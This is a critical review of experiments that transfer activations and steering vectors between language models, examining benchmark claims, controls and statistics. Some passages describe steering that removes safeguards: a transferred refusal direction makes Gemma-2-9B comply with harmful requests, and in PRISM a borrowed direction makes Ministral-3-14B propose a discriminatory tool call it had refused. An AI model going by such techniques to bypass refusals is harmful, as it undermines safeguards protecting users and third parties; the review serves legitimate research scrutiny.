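The benchmarks pair two different models, with the 3B Llama as sender and the 8B Llama as receiver, and both read the same question. GSM8K consists of grade-school mathematics problems. Five other tests come from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For the biographies, the models describe a famous computer scientist, and Llama-3.1-8B, the same model that serves as receiver, grades the result fact by fact. In the text condition, called debate, each model answers, reads the other's answer and revises its own. These are the scores, in percent, on 100 questions from each test:

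| Set-up | Biographies | GSM8K | Psychology | Formal logic | Biology | Law | Public relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B alone | 79.4 | 58 | 30 | 16 | 11 | 0 | 26 |
| 8B alone | 83.9 | 60 | 65 | 42 | 50 | 20 | 53 |
| Text debate | 80.2 | 75 | 83 | 37 | 71 | 30 | 63 |
| Replacement | 84.6 | 64 | 85 | 47 | 78 | 30 | 74 |
| Replacement after W | 86.8 | 66 | 70 | 35 | 79 | 45 | 63 |

Plain replacement beat debate on five tests, tied on law and lost on GSM8K by 64 to 75. The headline gain of 27 percent is relative and comes from formal logic, where replacement scored 47 and debate scored 37. Half of that ten-point gap exists because debate did worse than the 8B model alone, which scored 42. In an appendix, Ramesh and Li ran a third round, which raised debate's formal logic score to 45 and cut the relative gain to 4 percent.

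With 100 questions, a ten-point difference has a margin of error of about fourteen points. The paper reports the formal logic score as 47.0 ± 0.1, but the standard error for 47 correct answers out of 100 is five points.

The full MMLU exam gives a more reliable comparison. Across its 57 subjects, replacement averaged 62.7 percent and debate 60.7. Ramesh and Li write in their text that replacement outperforms debate on 48 subjects, but their table shows 35 wins, 13 ties and 9 losses. Several of the largest losses are in subjects that need calculation. Replacement scored 28 percent to debate's 50 in both college physics and abstract algebra, and 58 to debate's 75 in elementary mathematics. Debate may have done better in these subjects because the sender can write out its working.

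The matrix W raised the law score from 30 to 45 but lowered scores in psychology by 15 points, formal logic by 12 and public relations by 11. Ramesh and Li suspected that the web text used to fit W resembled some benchmarks more than others. When they fitted W on GSM8K's own training questions, the GSM8K score rose from 66 to 78, which supports their suspicion. However, fitting W this way requires data from the task, and Ramesh and Li promote their method as needing none.

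### Other explanations for the benchmark gains

On the benchmarks, B already has the whole question, so A could add only its own knowledge or conclusions about it. The 3B model, used as A, seems to have had little of either to add in biology, where it scored 11 percent, yet its hidden state supposedly helped raise the score of the 8B model, used as B, from 50 to 78 percent.

The gain more likely came from the form of the answers. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing gives about 25 percent. On law the 3B model scored 0 and the 8B model 20, and the 3B model also scored below guessing on logic and biology. Even a model that guessed would almost certainly get some of 100 questions right, so the 3B model probably often failed to give its answer in the form that the scoring required.

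The sample answers in the appendix also support this. Of the five multiple-choice answers produced with injection, three end with the chosen letter in double angle brackets. Only one of the single-model answers does, and a mathematics answer from the 3B model stops just before the final number. The injected runs also tend to begin with numbered steps. The copied state largely determines B's first word, so it could have led B to answer more carefully and in a better format without passing on any knowledge. Sinii and colleagues found a similar effect inside one model, where a last-layer vector mainly made the answer begin with "To".

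In one sample problem, a host needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 invited guests, at $2 a bag. On their own, the 3B and 8B models both allow for absent guests twice and arrive at 9 bags. With injection from the 3B model, the 8B model correctly finds 12 bags and $24. Since the 3B model was heading for the same mistake, it is hard to see how its conclusion could have corrected the answer. A change in how the 8B model approached the problem would explain the correction better, although this is a single published example.

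Ramesh and Li also paired the 8B model with a copy of itself. The copy wrote an answer, and they put its hidden state from the end of that answer into the receiver. Scores rose from 65 to 85 in psychology, from 50 to 74 in biology, from 20 to 40 in law and from 53 to 79 in public relations. These gains are about as large as those with the 3B sender, but they can't have come from a different model's knowledge, because the copy has no knowledge that the original lacks. Writing two answers may have helped, as it can when one model checks its own work.

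Another variant had the 3B model, A, reason to an answer before passing on its state. That state should hold more of A's conclusions, so scores should have risen if B were using them. Instead, they fell on five of the seven tests, including a drop from 47 to 26 on formal logic, and rose only from 64 to 66 on GSM8K. Ramesh and Li conclude that B does its own reasoning and doesn't need A's. They may be right, but that would leave less for A's state to contribute.

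None of the benchmark runs used a mismatched message, meaning A's state for a different question. This control would have helped to separate these explanations. Zhang and Emu (2026) recommend it in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, and *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025) includes a version of it.

### Across model families, and from large to small

Ramesh and Li repeated the biography and GSM8K tests with Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 models, this time without W.

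| Sender → receiver | Biographies: receiver alone | Debate | Injection | GSM8K: receiver alone | Debate | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B → Llama 8B | 83.9 | 80.2 | 84.6 | 60 | 75 | 64 |
| Qwen 1.5B → Qwen 3B | 85.5 | 63.2 | 89.6 | 35 | 65 | 70 |
| Gemma 2B → Gemma 9B | 94.6 | 70.3 | 88.1 | 80 | 70 | 90 |
| Qwen 1.5B → Llama 3B | 79.4 | 75.4 | 79.5 | 58 | 75 | 75 |
| Llama 3B → Gemma 2B | 83.0 | 62.5 | 84.0 | 45 | 55 | 60 |
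| Qwen 1.5B → Gemma 2B | 83.0 | 49.3 | 73.0 | 45 | 50 | 55 |

The Harvard researchers write that injection beats debate in every case, but it lost once and tied once on GSM8K. It won every time on biographies, but the scoring favoured it because the debate score averages both models' biographies, including the weaker model's, while the injection score counts only the receiver's. Compared with the receiver working alone, injection lowered the biography score from 94.6 to 88.1 for Gemma 9B and from 83.0 to 73.0 for Gemma 2B with a Qwen sender.

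Copying an activation can work even between models from unrelated families, although there is no reason to expect their coordinates to match. Ramesh and Li suggest that B can still function after a change to one token, or that different models come to represent the world in similar ways (the platonic representation hypothesis). But similar representations would not fully explain the result, because two models can arrange their concepts in the same shape and still have different axes.

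In support, they show that the biography gain over the average of the two models was larger for pairs with more similar activations. They measured similarity as follows, where the rows of X and Y are the two models' activations on the same 3,072 sentences and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries:

similarity = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖X‖² ‖Y‖²)

Rotating either model's space leaves this number unchanged, so it doesn't measure whether the axes line up, which direct copying depends on. There were also only six pairs.

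In most of these runs, a smaller model sends its state to a larger one. Ramesh and Li also reversed the main pair, so that the 8B Llama sent its state to the 3B Llama. The 3B model scored 81.5 on biographies and 61 on GSM8K, compared with 79.4 and 58 alone. The biography score was still below the 8B model's own 83.9, although Ramesh and Li describe both scores as higher than those of either model alone. The three-point gain on GSM8K, measured on 100 problems, is well within what chance could produce, and the same two models scored 75 on those problems when they exchanged text.

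## A converted activation that matched well and did not help: Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M

Ramesh and Li mostly copied activations between models without converting them, and they usually reported better answers. Peiyan Zhang and Jason Xin, two independent researchers, instead converted the activations in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*. They fitted a map between two closely related models, and its outputs pointed in nearly the same direction as the receiver's own activations. Adding these outputs at low strength made no clear difference to the receiver's answers, and replacing the receiver's activations with them ruined the answers.

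### Two models from one family

The Pythia models are open research models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. According to *Wiring Beats Blending* (2026), they share training data, a tokenizer and an architecture, and differ only in width and depth. The sender was Pythia-160M (width 768) and the receiver was Pythia-410M (width 1,024). The shared tokenizer keeps their token positions aligned.

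Zhang and Xin read the sender's activations at layer 8 and wrote to the receiver at layer 16, about two thirds of the way through each model. They chose these layers before the final run and didn't search for a better pair. They trained a linear map on receiver activations scaled to length 1. The map fit these scaled activations well, explaining 88 percent of their variation. The average cosine similarity was about 0.97, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

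The test had 396 multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts from a passage. Both models read the passage and the question. The receiver then wrote up to 64 tokens, and its output counted as correct if the right answer appeared anywhere in it as a complete word or phrase. Requiring the output to contain only the answer would have given a score of zero in every condition, since the receiver never gave the answer alone.

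In the text condition, the sender read the passage and wrote up to 128 tokens. The receiver saw this text and the question but not the passage.

| What the receiver worked with | Correct, % |
|---|---|
| Passage and question, no injection | 8.8 |
| The sender's text and the question | 8.3 |
| Converted states, added at strength 0.01 | 9.3 |
| Converted states, blended in at strength 0.30 | 4.9 |
| Converted states in place of its own | 0.25 |
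| The same, rescaled to the receiver's usual length | 0.8 |
| Converted states for a different question | 0.5 |
| Zeros in place of its own states | 0.25 |
| Random vectors of the usual length | 0 |
| Its own states, written back through the hook | 8.8 |

Ramesh and Li replaced the state of one token. In this experiment, converted states replaced those of every token in the prompt, so the receiver's remaining layers received only converted states.

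### What the controls rule out

Writing the receiver's own states back through the hook gave exactly the same score as no injection, so a faulty hook can't explain the failure.

The converted vectors may also have failed because they were too short. Their average length was 0.85, while the receiver's own states averaged 68.7, about 80 times as much. Replacing a state with such a short vector nearly erases it, and replacing states with zeros gave the same score of 0.25 percent. The mismatch arose because the map was trained on vectors of length 1, so it is not evidence about the two models. Rescaling the vectors removed the mismatch but raised the score only from one correct answer in 396 to three.

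Zhang and Xin take the random vectors to rule out the possibility that any vector of the right length would work. This would matter if the converted states had worked, but since they didn't, the random vectors only provide a floor for the score. The rescaled states scored within three answers of that floor.

The most informative control gave the receiver states from a different question. Zhang and Xin swapped converted states between prompts of equal length, leaving out 13 questions that had no partner, and the receiver got about two of the remaining 383 right. States from the right question scored lower than this before rescaling and only about one answer higher after it, so there is no sign that the receiver got anything specific to the question from them. Zhang and Xin misread this result. They conclude that "the sample identity of the translated state carries the residual signal", meaning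 that what little got through depended on having the right question's states, but in that case the right states should have done noticeably better than the wrong ones.

Adding the converted states raised the score by 0.42 points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.42 to 1.26, so the gain could easily be due to chance. The interval is too narrow, because it was calculated as if three runs on the same 396 questions were 1,188 separate comparisons.

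The small size of the addition is a larger problem. At a strength of 0.01, a vector of length 0.85 changed a state of length 68.7 by about one part in 8,000. Even a vector of the receiver's usual length would have changed it by only 1 percent. A score near the baseline was therefore likely whether or not the receiver could use the content.

Apart from full replacement, the only stronger setting was the blend at 0.30, a value kept from an earlier pilot. Unless Zhang and Xin rescaled the vectors before blending, this mostly shrank the receiver's state by 30 percent and added almost nothing. They didn't test adding a properly scaled vector at moderate strength, which often works best when steering a single model.

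### How a vector can score 0.97 and carry nothing useful

Suppose the receiver's state is (4, 1) for one question and (4, −1) for another, and only the second entry depends on the question. If a map always returns (4, 0), its output has a cosine similarity of 4/√17, or 0.97, with both states but contains no information about which question the sender read. Even the two true states have a similarity of 15/17, or 0.88, with each other.

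Real activations often share a large component in this way. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, compared the last-token states of different prompts. The average cosine similarity was about 0.8 in Pythia-6.9B and about 0.2 in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports similarities above 0.85 between random pairs of states halfway through models from five families. *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an extreme case in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture. The final states for ten sentences on subjects such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza had an average similarity of 0.9999.

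These figures let us estimate the score of a map that ignores its input. For vectors of length 1, the average similarity to their common average direction is the square root of the average similarity between pairs. With 0.8 between pairs, a map that always returned the average direction would score about 0.89. If Pythia-410M resembles the larger Pythia model, a map could reach most of the 0.97 without using any information from the sender.

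A constant component can't explain the other measure, an R² of 0.88, because R² (the share of variation explained) is normally computed after subtracting the average. A component that doesn't help the receiver could inflate R² only if it varied from token to token.

The identity of the current token fits that description. The model card *Linear operators between language model families* warns that token identity dominates the residual streams of any two models, so R² is high even for unrelated ones. The receiver was reading the same tokens as the sender, so information about which token is at each position would not help it. An R² of 0.88 is also ordinary for the Pythia family. *Wiring Beats Blending* found 0.84 between two Pythia sizes on texts not used to fit its map.

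Massive activations, a handful of entries with values hundreds or thousands of times the typical one, may add to the effect. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as concentrated at a single token position and nearly the same for every input, so a map should be able to predict them easily. Gallego-Feliciano (2025) studied them throughout the Pythia family in *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*. Massive activations could also explain some of the damage, because removing them can make a model worse. If Zhang and Xin rescaled every token's state to the same average length, they would have made the state with the massive entries far too short and most of the others too long.

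All of this is a hypothesis about the Pythia map, since none of these sources tested it. The closest evidence comes from a research log on the same receiver, *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026). In its experiment, reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder replaced the states at layer 12 of Pythia-410M. A sparse autoencoder is a network that describes each activation with a few active features, here eight. The reconstructions had an R² of 0.96, but the model's loss, a measure of its errors in predicting the next token, rose by about 76 percent. Nearly all the variation at that layer lay along one direction, so getting that direction right was enough for a high R².

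The autoencoders in the log had little training, which probably accounts for part of the damage. R² can be insensitive to this damage. On the smaller Pythia-70M, training with five times as much data cut the rise in loss from 66 to 33 percent but raised R² only from 0.81 to 0.86.

A map fitted by least squares has the same weakness, because predicting whatever varies most reduces its error most. *Representation biases* (2025) shows that some features account for much more of the variation in a model's activations than others that play a similar part in its computation. Missing a feature that varies little barely increases the map's error, even if the receiver's answer depends on that feature. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) similarly found that a few entries in the activations dominated cosine similarity but did not dominate the models' behavior.

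There are better ways to check a map before injecting anything. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) found that even random pairs of states had similarities of at least 0.74 at every layer, so the researchers subtracted the average state before making comparisons. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses a retrieval test. The map converts the sender's state for one of 20 new questions, and the test checks whether the result matches the receiver's state for that question better than the receiver's states for the other 19. Guessing would score 5 percent, as would a map that always returned the average state. Trained maps scored 45 to 50 percent for three pairs of ordinary left-to-right models, but only 5 percent from Qwen2-0.5B to FLAN-T5, which has a different design. Passing the test shows that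 the converted state identifies the question, but the receiver may still be unable to use it.

### What the Pythia experiment could have detected

Zhang and Xin conclude that a close match on this kind of measure does not mean the receiver can use the activation. Their replacement results support this, since states with a similarity of 0.97 to the receiver's own cut its score from 8.8 percent to below 1 percent.

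The experiment had little chance of showing whether useful content can pass between these models. As in the Harvard benchmarks, both models read the same material, so the sender, which was the smaller model, could add only its own reasoning.

Replacing everything with a smaller model's states is also an unlikely way to improve a larger one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, ran the first part of one model, converted its states with an affine map, and let a second model finish the computation. These are the losses on ordinary web text, where lower is better:

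| Sender → receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M → Pythia-160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 |
| GPT-2 small → GPT-2 medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 |
| Gemma-2-2B → Gemma-2-9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 |

The joined GPT-2 models did almost exactly as well as the small model alone. Chen and colleagues conclude that the weaker model generally limits the result. So even a nearly perfect map from Pythia-160M should lower Pythia-410M's performance toward that of the smaller model.

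The joined Pythia models also did worse than either model alone, but they could still predict text, so replacement doesn't have to destroy a Pythia receiver's ability to do so. One difference is that Chen and colleagues fitted their map to activations at their natural lengths. The tests also differ. A receiver that gets only 35 of 396 answers right may drop to almost none after a moderate loss of ability, so a score near zero doesn't show that it has collapsed completely.

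Some of those 35 may not have been real answers. Zhang and Xin used rules to sort 65 outputs that contained the answer's letters. In 31, the letters were only part of something else. In 29, the right word appeared but not as the answer to the question. Only five gave a correct answer within a longer text, and all five came from the text condition.

The published command for this audit takes five outputs from each results file. The text condition had only one file, so the five correct answers may be the audit's entire sample from that condition. If so, text may have helped more than 8.3 against 8.8 percent suggests, because its successes were real answers while many of the baseline's were accidents. Five cases are very few, but checking all 68 successes from the two conditions by hand would take about an hour.

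The text condition is also puzzling because the receiver did about as well without the passage as with it. Either the sender's text contained what the receiver needed, or the receiver was hardly using the passage. A run with the question alone would have shown which. Zhang and Xin acknowledge that their receiver is weak and that a stronger one or an easier task could give different results.

They advise future work to train the map on how well the receiver performs with the converted states, as well as on how closely those states match the receiver's own. However, *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) found that maps trained on task performance tended to produce states unlike those the network normally computes, and made very different layers look alike. Such a map could raise the receiver's score by learning something about the task, without passing on anything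 from the sender, so a control that sends states for the wrong question would be essential.

### A reported success between Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B

In *Direct Semantic Communication Between Large Language Models via Vector Translation*, Yang and Eshraghian (2025) of the University of California, Santa Cruz, reached the opposite conclusion with a much lower similarity. They connected Llama-2-7B to Mistral-7B-Instruct, which both have a width of 4,096 but come from different developers.

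Their translator is a small neural network that compresses a Llama vector from 4,096 numbers to 512, passes it through an attention module and expands it back to 4,096. Training mainly rewarded closeness to Mistral's vector for the same content. It also rewarded recovering the original vector after a round-trip translation, telling matching pairs from non-matching ones, and keeping the overall spread of the vectors natural.

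For the test, Yang and Eshraghian wrote a full and a short prompt on each of five topics. The full prompt on machine learning asked for a basic understanding and examples of its uses in industry, and the short one was just "machine learning". Llama read the full prompt, and Mistral read the short one. Yang and Eshraghian then blended the translated vector into Mistral's last three layers at a strength of 0.3, changing only the last three token positions and only at the start of the answer.

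The translated vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.538 with their targets, ranging from 0.393 for photosynthesis to 0.629 for machine learning. Yang and Eshraghian describe the average as 5.38 times what chance would give. Every such multiple in their results is the similarity divided by 0.1, and they don't explain where 0.1 comes from. Random directions at this width are almost at right angles, so their similarity is close to zero, but real hidden states from different prompts can be far more similar.

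Using Schulte and Rügamer's figure of about 0.2 for Mistral-7B, a translator that ignored the topic and always returned the average direction would score about 0.45. This is only a rough guide, because the 0.2 comes from Wikipedia text and the untuned version of Mistral. Five prompts that ask for the same kind of explanation probably give more similar states than random Wikipedia passages do, which would bring that translator's score closer to 0.538 or even above it.

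Translation from Llama to Mistral scored about twice as high as the reverse, at 0.683 against 0.339. Yang and Eshraghian infer that general-purpose models have more transferable representations than instruction-tuned ones. One pair of models can't establish this, since Llama and Mistral differ in much besides instruction tuning. The first score is also measured against Mistral's vectors and the second against Llama's. If Mistral's vectors are more similar to one another than Llama's are, the first score will be higher regardless of which model is the sender. A fairer test would compare the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral as senders to the same Llama model.

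The evidence that the message changed Mistral's answers is one printed example and the researchers' own reading of the other answers. With the short prompt alone, Mistral defined machine learning and listed its main types. With the injection, it described medical imaging, shopping recommendations and factory equipment maintenance, which is closer to what the full prompt requested. Yang and Eshraghian also report that injection did not disrupt code or arithmetic in a small number of tests. This could mean that the message was useful and gentle enough to leave those tasks intact, or that the vector hardly affected the model.

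Even if the change in the machine-learning answer is real, the translated vector may not have contained anything about machine learning. The short prompt already gave Mistral the topic. As the paper describes them, all five full prompts included a request for applications as well as an explanation, so a fixed "give applications" direction would have been enough to produce the change. Injecting the photosynthesis vector while Mistral answered the machine-learning prompt would have tested this. If the answer still mentioned hospitals and factories, the vector was pushing answers toward applications whatever the topic. If it mentioned leaves and sunlight, that would have been much better evidence that the vector had carried content from Llama to Mistral.

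## Steering a large model with a direction found in a small one

A steering vector should be easier to transfer than an activation computed for one question, because it only has to push the receiver toward a general behavior, such as refusing requests or mentioning dogs. Several teams have computed such vectors in a small model, converted them, and added them to a larger model of the same family.

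### Two early versions

*Toy Problem*, a post on an AI alignment forum, poses a puzzle that led to one early proposal. A simple program has sorted a collection of books by topic and found a cluster of detective stories. How could someone use that cluster to make GPT write detective stories, without limiting GPT to the program's crude definition of a detective story?

One forum user suggested computing a "detective story" vector in GPT-2 small, fitting a linear map from layer 3 of its 12 layers to layer 12 of the 48 in GPT-2 XL, and adding the converted vector there. The user worried that a vector computed directly in a powerful model might not do what people wanted, for instance if the model was deceptive. If the converted vector made GPT-2 XL write detective stories, this would be good evidence that the two models shared the concept, since nobody had tuned the vector or the map for that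 result. It would not show that GPT-2 XL was using a richer concept than the small model's, which solving the puzzle requires. The user also expected GPT-2 small to be too weak and suggested using GPT-2 XL and Vicuna-13B instead.

Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, transferred a matrix instead of a vector. A model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of its final hidden state c and that token's output vector e. Their method, LM-Steer, learns a matrix W from examples of toxic and non-toxic text and adds a second term to the score:

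score = c · e + ε(c · We)

ε sets the strength. To use W in a second model, they fitted a linear map H on 4,000 words that both vocabularies contain. For each word, H maps the second model's vector e′ close to the first model's vector e. Replacing e with He′ and c with Hc′ turns the added term into c′ · (HᵀWH)e′, so the second model can use the matrix HᵀWH, which has the right size for its vectors.

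Han and colleagues trained W in GPT-2 large and transferred it to models ranging from GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, to GPT-J, with 6 billion. Toxicity fell in all of them, but they give exact scores only for models smaller than GPT-2 large. They scored the most toxic of 25 continuations of each prompt from 0 to 1 and averaged the results across prompts. GPT-2 small scored 0.527 without steering, 0.307 with the transferred matrix and 0.296 with a matrix of its own. GPT-2 medium scored 0.308 with the transferred matrix and 0.215 with its own. Because the map was imprecise and made the text unstable, they had to cut ε to a tenth of its usual value. LM-Steer changes only the model's final scores for possible next words, so these results left open whether a direction from the middle of a small model would work in the middle of a large one.

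### The transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect that a direction found in a small model would steer a large one. In *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, they propose that if two models share a tokenizer and training data, an affine map can approximately convert one model's hidden states into the other's at suitable layers.

Suppose that all the features such models learn, for instance that a text is in French or mentions a dog, belong to one large shared space, and let f be a text's position in it. Each model stores its own compressed version of f:

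small model: h_S = P_S f + b_S

large model: h_T = P_T f + b_T

The matrices P_S and P_T differ, so the two models' numbers look unrelated. To get from one to the other, one can undo the small model's compression as far as possible and then apply the large model's:

h_T ≈ P_T P_S⁺(h_S − b_S) + b_T

P_S⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of P_S, the closest thing it has to an inverse. Bello and colleagues write this as an equality, but it is exact only if the small model keeps everything about f that the large one does. If the large model represents irony and the small one doesn't, no map can recover irony from the small model's state.

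Some evidence for a shared space comes from comparing sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, each with a list of 16,384 feature vectors. Fitting a linear map from the large model's list to the small model's left a total error of 114, far less than the same procedure left with random matrices.

The error of 114 is about what unrelated features would give. Feature vectors in autoencoders of this kind normally have length 1. If these do, the small model's whole list has a size of √16,384 = 128, and the map accounted for 1 − (114/128)², or 21 percent, of the list's squared size. A regression with 3,584 inputs (the larger model's width) and 16,384 examples accounts for about 3,584/16,384, or 22 percent, by chance. Separately trained autoencoders number their features in arbitrary order, so feature 500 in one list has no particular connection to feature 500 in the other. The random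 matrices may have left larger errors simply because their entries were larger. The evidence for the hypothesis therefore comes from the steering experiments.

### From Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B

Bello and colleagues' procedure has four steps:

1. **Find the direction.** They run two sets of prompts through the 2B model and compute the mean difference v between its hidden states at the last token. For refusal, the sets are 128 harmless instructions and 128 harmful requests.
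2. **Fit the map.** They run ten million tokens of text through both models and train a matrix A and an offset p to predict the 9B model's state at layer 20 from the 2B model's state at layer 20. A has about 8.3 million entries.
3. **Convert.** The new vector is ṽ = Av + p.
4. **Add.** At every token, the 9B model's state becomes h + αṽ/‖ṽ‖.

The third step probably contains a mistake. The offset p should cancel when a map converts a steering vector, but adding it gives every converted vector the same extra component, whatever the behavior. The choice of layers is also odd, because Bello and colleagues recommend layers at similar relative depths, but layer 20 is 77 percent of the way through the 2B model and 48 percent through the 9B model.

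The converted vectors visibly changed what the 9B model wrote. With a vector for dogs, it continued a passage about spreading confusion by writing about a dog-catcher, fleas and a puppy in obedience training. In tests with three concepts (dogs, French and capital letters), converting a sparse autoencoder's feature values steered the 9B model better than converting the 2B model's hidden states. Bello and colleagues had expected this, because recovering the features from a hidden state can lose information.

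In the refusal test, they report that the converted direction made the 9B chat model comply with harmful requests as readily as its own direction did. GPT-4.1 judged whether each response was harmless. With only 15 responses at each strength, each average has a standard error of up to 13 percentage points, so the test could have missed a sizeable difference between the two directions.

A larger test used multiple-choice questions on 13 behaviors. For each question, Bello and colleagues subtracted the model's score for the answer without the behavior from its score for the answer with it. They then measured the correlation between the results with the 9B model's own vector and with the converted one:

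| Behavior | Average correlation | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Believing that no humans are watching it | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Narcissism | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| Willingness to use force for good ends | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Average utilitarianism | 0.92 | 0.05 |
| Deontology | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Awareness of having web-based training | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| Opposition to LGBTQ rights | 0.89 | 0.13 |
| Belief that AI is no threat to humanity's existence | 0.88 | 0.08 |
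| Openness | 0.88 | 0.08 |
| Awareness of being a good text model | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Awareness of being a text model | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Accepting correction | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.73 | 0.34 |

Bello and colleagues conclude that the converted vectors are about as effective as the model's own, but these correlations can't establish that. Some questions bring out the behavior much more than others even without steering, so two vectors that hardly affected the model would give a correlation close to 1, and at a strength of zero it would be exactly 1. A random vector would have been a control, and the average change in score would have shown how far each vector moved the answers. The low correlations for immediate rewards are more informative, because the two vectors evidently had quite different effects at those strengths.

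Converting a vector from the small model saves no work if someone needs only one, even if the converted vector is as good as the large model's own. Computing the refusal vector directly takes 256 short prompts, whereas fitting the map takes ten million tokens in both models. Transfer makes more sense if one map can convert many vectors, or if the large model's own vector is hard to compute. Bello and colleagues also note that Oozeer and colleagues had mixed or negative results with affine maps in work from about the same time on transferring methods for removing backdoors.

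### Fitting the map on vocabulary

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) fits a map between two models without running any text through them. It uses the output vectors with which each model scores its vocabulary. Models with the same tokenizer have one such vector for each token, so the vectors are already paired. Lee and colleagues take 100,000 tokens and use least squares to find the matrix A that best converts the small model's output vectors into the large model's. They then multiply a steering vector from the small model by A and add the result to the large model's hidden states.

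The paper's explanation starts from the last layer, where adding a token's output vector to the hidden state makes that token more likely. A vector added at an earlier layer can persist in the residual stream to the last layer. Steering vectors also tend to lie near the output vectors of related words. If a vector in the small model is roughly 0.6 times the output vector for "wait" plus 0.4 times the output vector for "later", the map A turns it into roughly the same mixture of the large model's output vectors. This suggests the method should work best for behaviors that particular words can express.

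Lee and colleagues checked what the converted vectors meant by finding the tokens nearest to them. In Llama-3 3B, a vector for preferring immediate rewards lies near "simple" and "straight". The corresponding converted vector from the 8B model lies near "straightforward", "simpler" and "immediate". With the sign reversed, both models' vectors from a later layer lie near forms of "wait".

The steering tests on Llama-3 8B used vectors for seven behaviors, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. One question offers the model a million dollars today or a billion in a year. The tests measured how likely the model was to choose the answer showing the behavior as the vector's strength varied. In most cases, vectors from the 1B and 3B models produced trends similar to those from the 8B model's own vector. Another test subtracted a toxicity vector in GPT-2 models while they continued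 1,199 prompts chosen to elicit toxic text. A vector from another model usually worked about as well as the model's own.

These tests don't include a random vector or a map fitted to wrongly paired tokens as controls. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, which also pairs vectors by word, includes both. It also avoids splitting words with the same stem between the fitting and test sets, so that a map fitted on "wait" isn't tested on steering toward "waiting".

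The method also depends on the two models arranging their vocabularies similarly. Lee and colleagues took 20,000 tokens, computed the cosine between every pair in each model, and compared the results across models. The output vectors of the Llama-3 models and most GPT-2 models matched well, but those of the Gemma-2 models showed low similarity. Gemma-2 models therefore have less shared structure for a vocabulary-based map to use. Bello and colleagues reported successful transfer in this family with a map fitted on hidden states.

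### PRISM and unsafe tool calls

*PRISM* applied transfer to models that call software tools, for example to search records or send messages. Such a model can refuse a request in words and still propose the harmful action, so the researchers counted proposed tool calls and ignored refusals in the text. In one scenario, a user asks the model to exclude job candidates who went to public school or live in poor neighborhoods. Ministral-3-14B refused, but when the researchers added a direction from Ministral-3-8B, the larger model proposed a tool call that filtered out those candidates.

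To find the direction, they gave the small model 35 harmful scenarios in five languages and sampled four responses to each version. Let z be the share of the four responses that contained an unsafe call, z̄ the average share in that language, and h the hidden state just before the response. For each language they computed:

d = average of (z − z̄)h

They added the five results and scaled the sum to length 1. The final direction points toward the states that preceded unsafe calls.

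The researchers fitted their ridge map on 1,024 harmless inputs, using only the 256 directions along which each model's activations varied most (its top principal components). Unlike Bello and colleagues, they dropped the offset.

Restricting the map to 256 components discards much of the direction. The components kept only 24 percent of its squared length for Qwen, 42 percent for Llama and 59 percent for Ministral. The final test had 40 scenarios in five languages, with four responses to each version. To raise the number of unsafe calls, the researchers added the direction while a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. To lower it, they subtracted the direction and left that instruction out. These are the changes in the share of responses with an unsafe call, in percentage points:

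| Sender → receiver | Goal | Rate without steering, % | Borrowed direction | Receiver's own direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B → 27B | More unsafe calls | 0.0 | +76.0 | +0.9 |
| Ministral-3-8B → 14B | More unsafe calls | 0.8 | +3.6 | +7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → 70B | More unsafe calls | 4.4 | +27.5 | +76.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B → 14B | Fewer unsafe calls | 18.6 | −7.7 | −2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B → 70B | Fewer unsafe calls | 48.4 | −35.2 | −29.9 |

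The borrowed direction had by far its largest advantage in Qwen3.5-27B. That model made unsafe calls in only 1 percent of responses even without the instruction to refuse, so there were probably too few examples to compute a good direction of its own. Borrowing from a small model should help most in this situation. But the borrowed direction was also applied at strength 8 and the model's own at strength 4, because the researchers chose each strength separately. In Ministral, unequal strengths explain the borrowed direction's apparent advantage in reducing unsafe calls, since the model's own direction cut them by 10.5 points at the same strength. In Llama, the model's own direction produced many more unsafe calls, but it was applied at twice the strength of the borrowed one.

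There was no comparable test of reducing unsafe calls in Qwen. During development, the 27B model proposed no calls with real consequences, so there was nothing to reduce and the selection procedure set the steering strength to zero.

Three random directions of the same length changed the rate by at most 1.6 points in any receiver, so disturbing the model in an arbitrary direction doesn't explain the effects. It is less clear whether the directions concern harm. The researchers computed another direction from whether a response contained any tool call, safe or unsafe. In the small models, its cosine similarity with the original direction was above 0.99. The researchers used only harmful requests to compute both directions, so the method could hardly distinguish a tendency to cause harm from a tendency to use tools.

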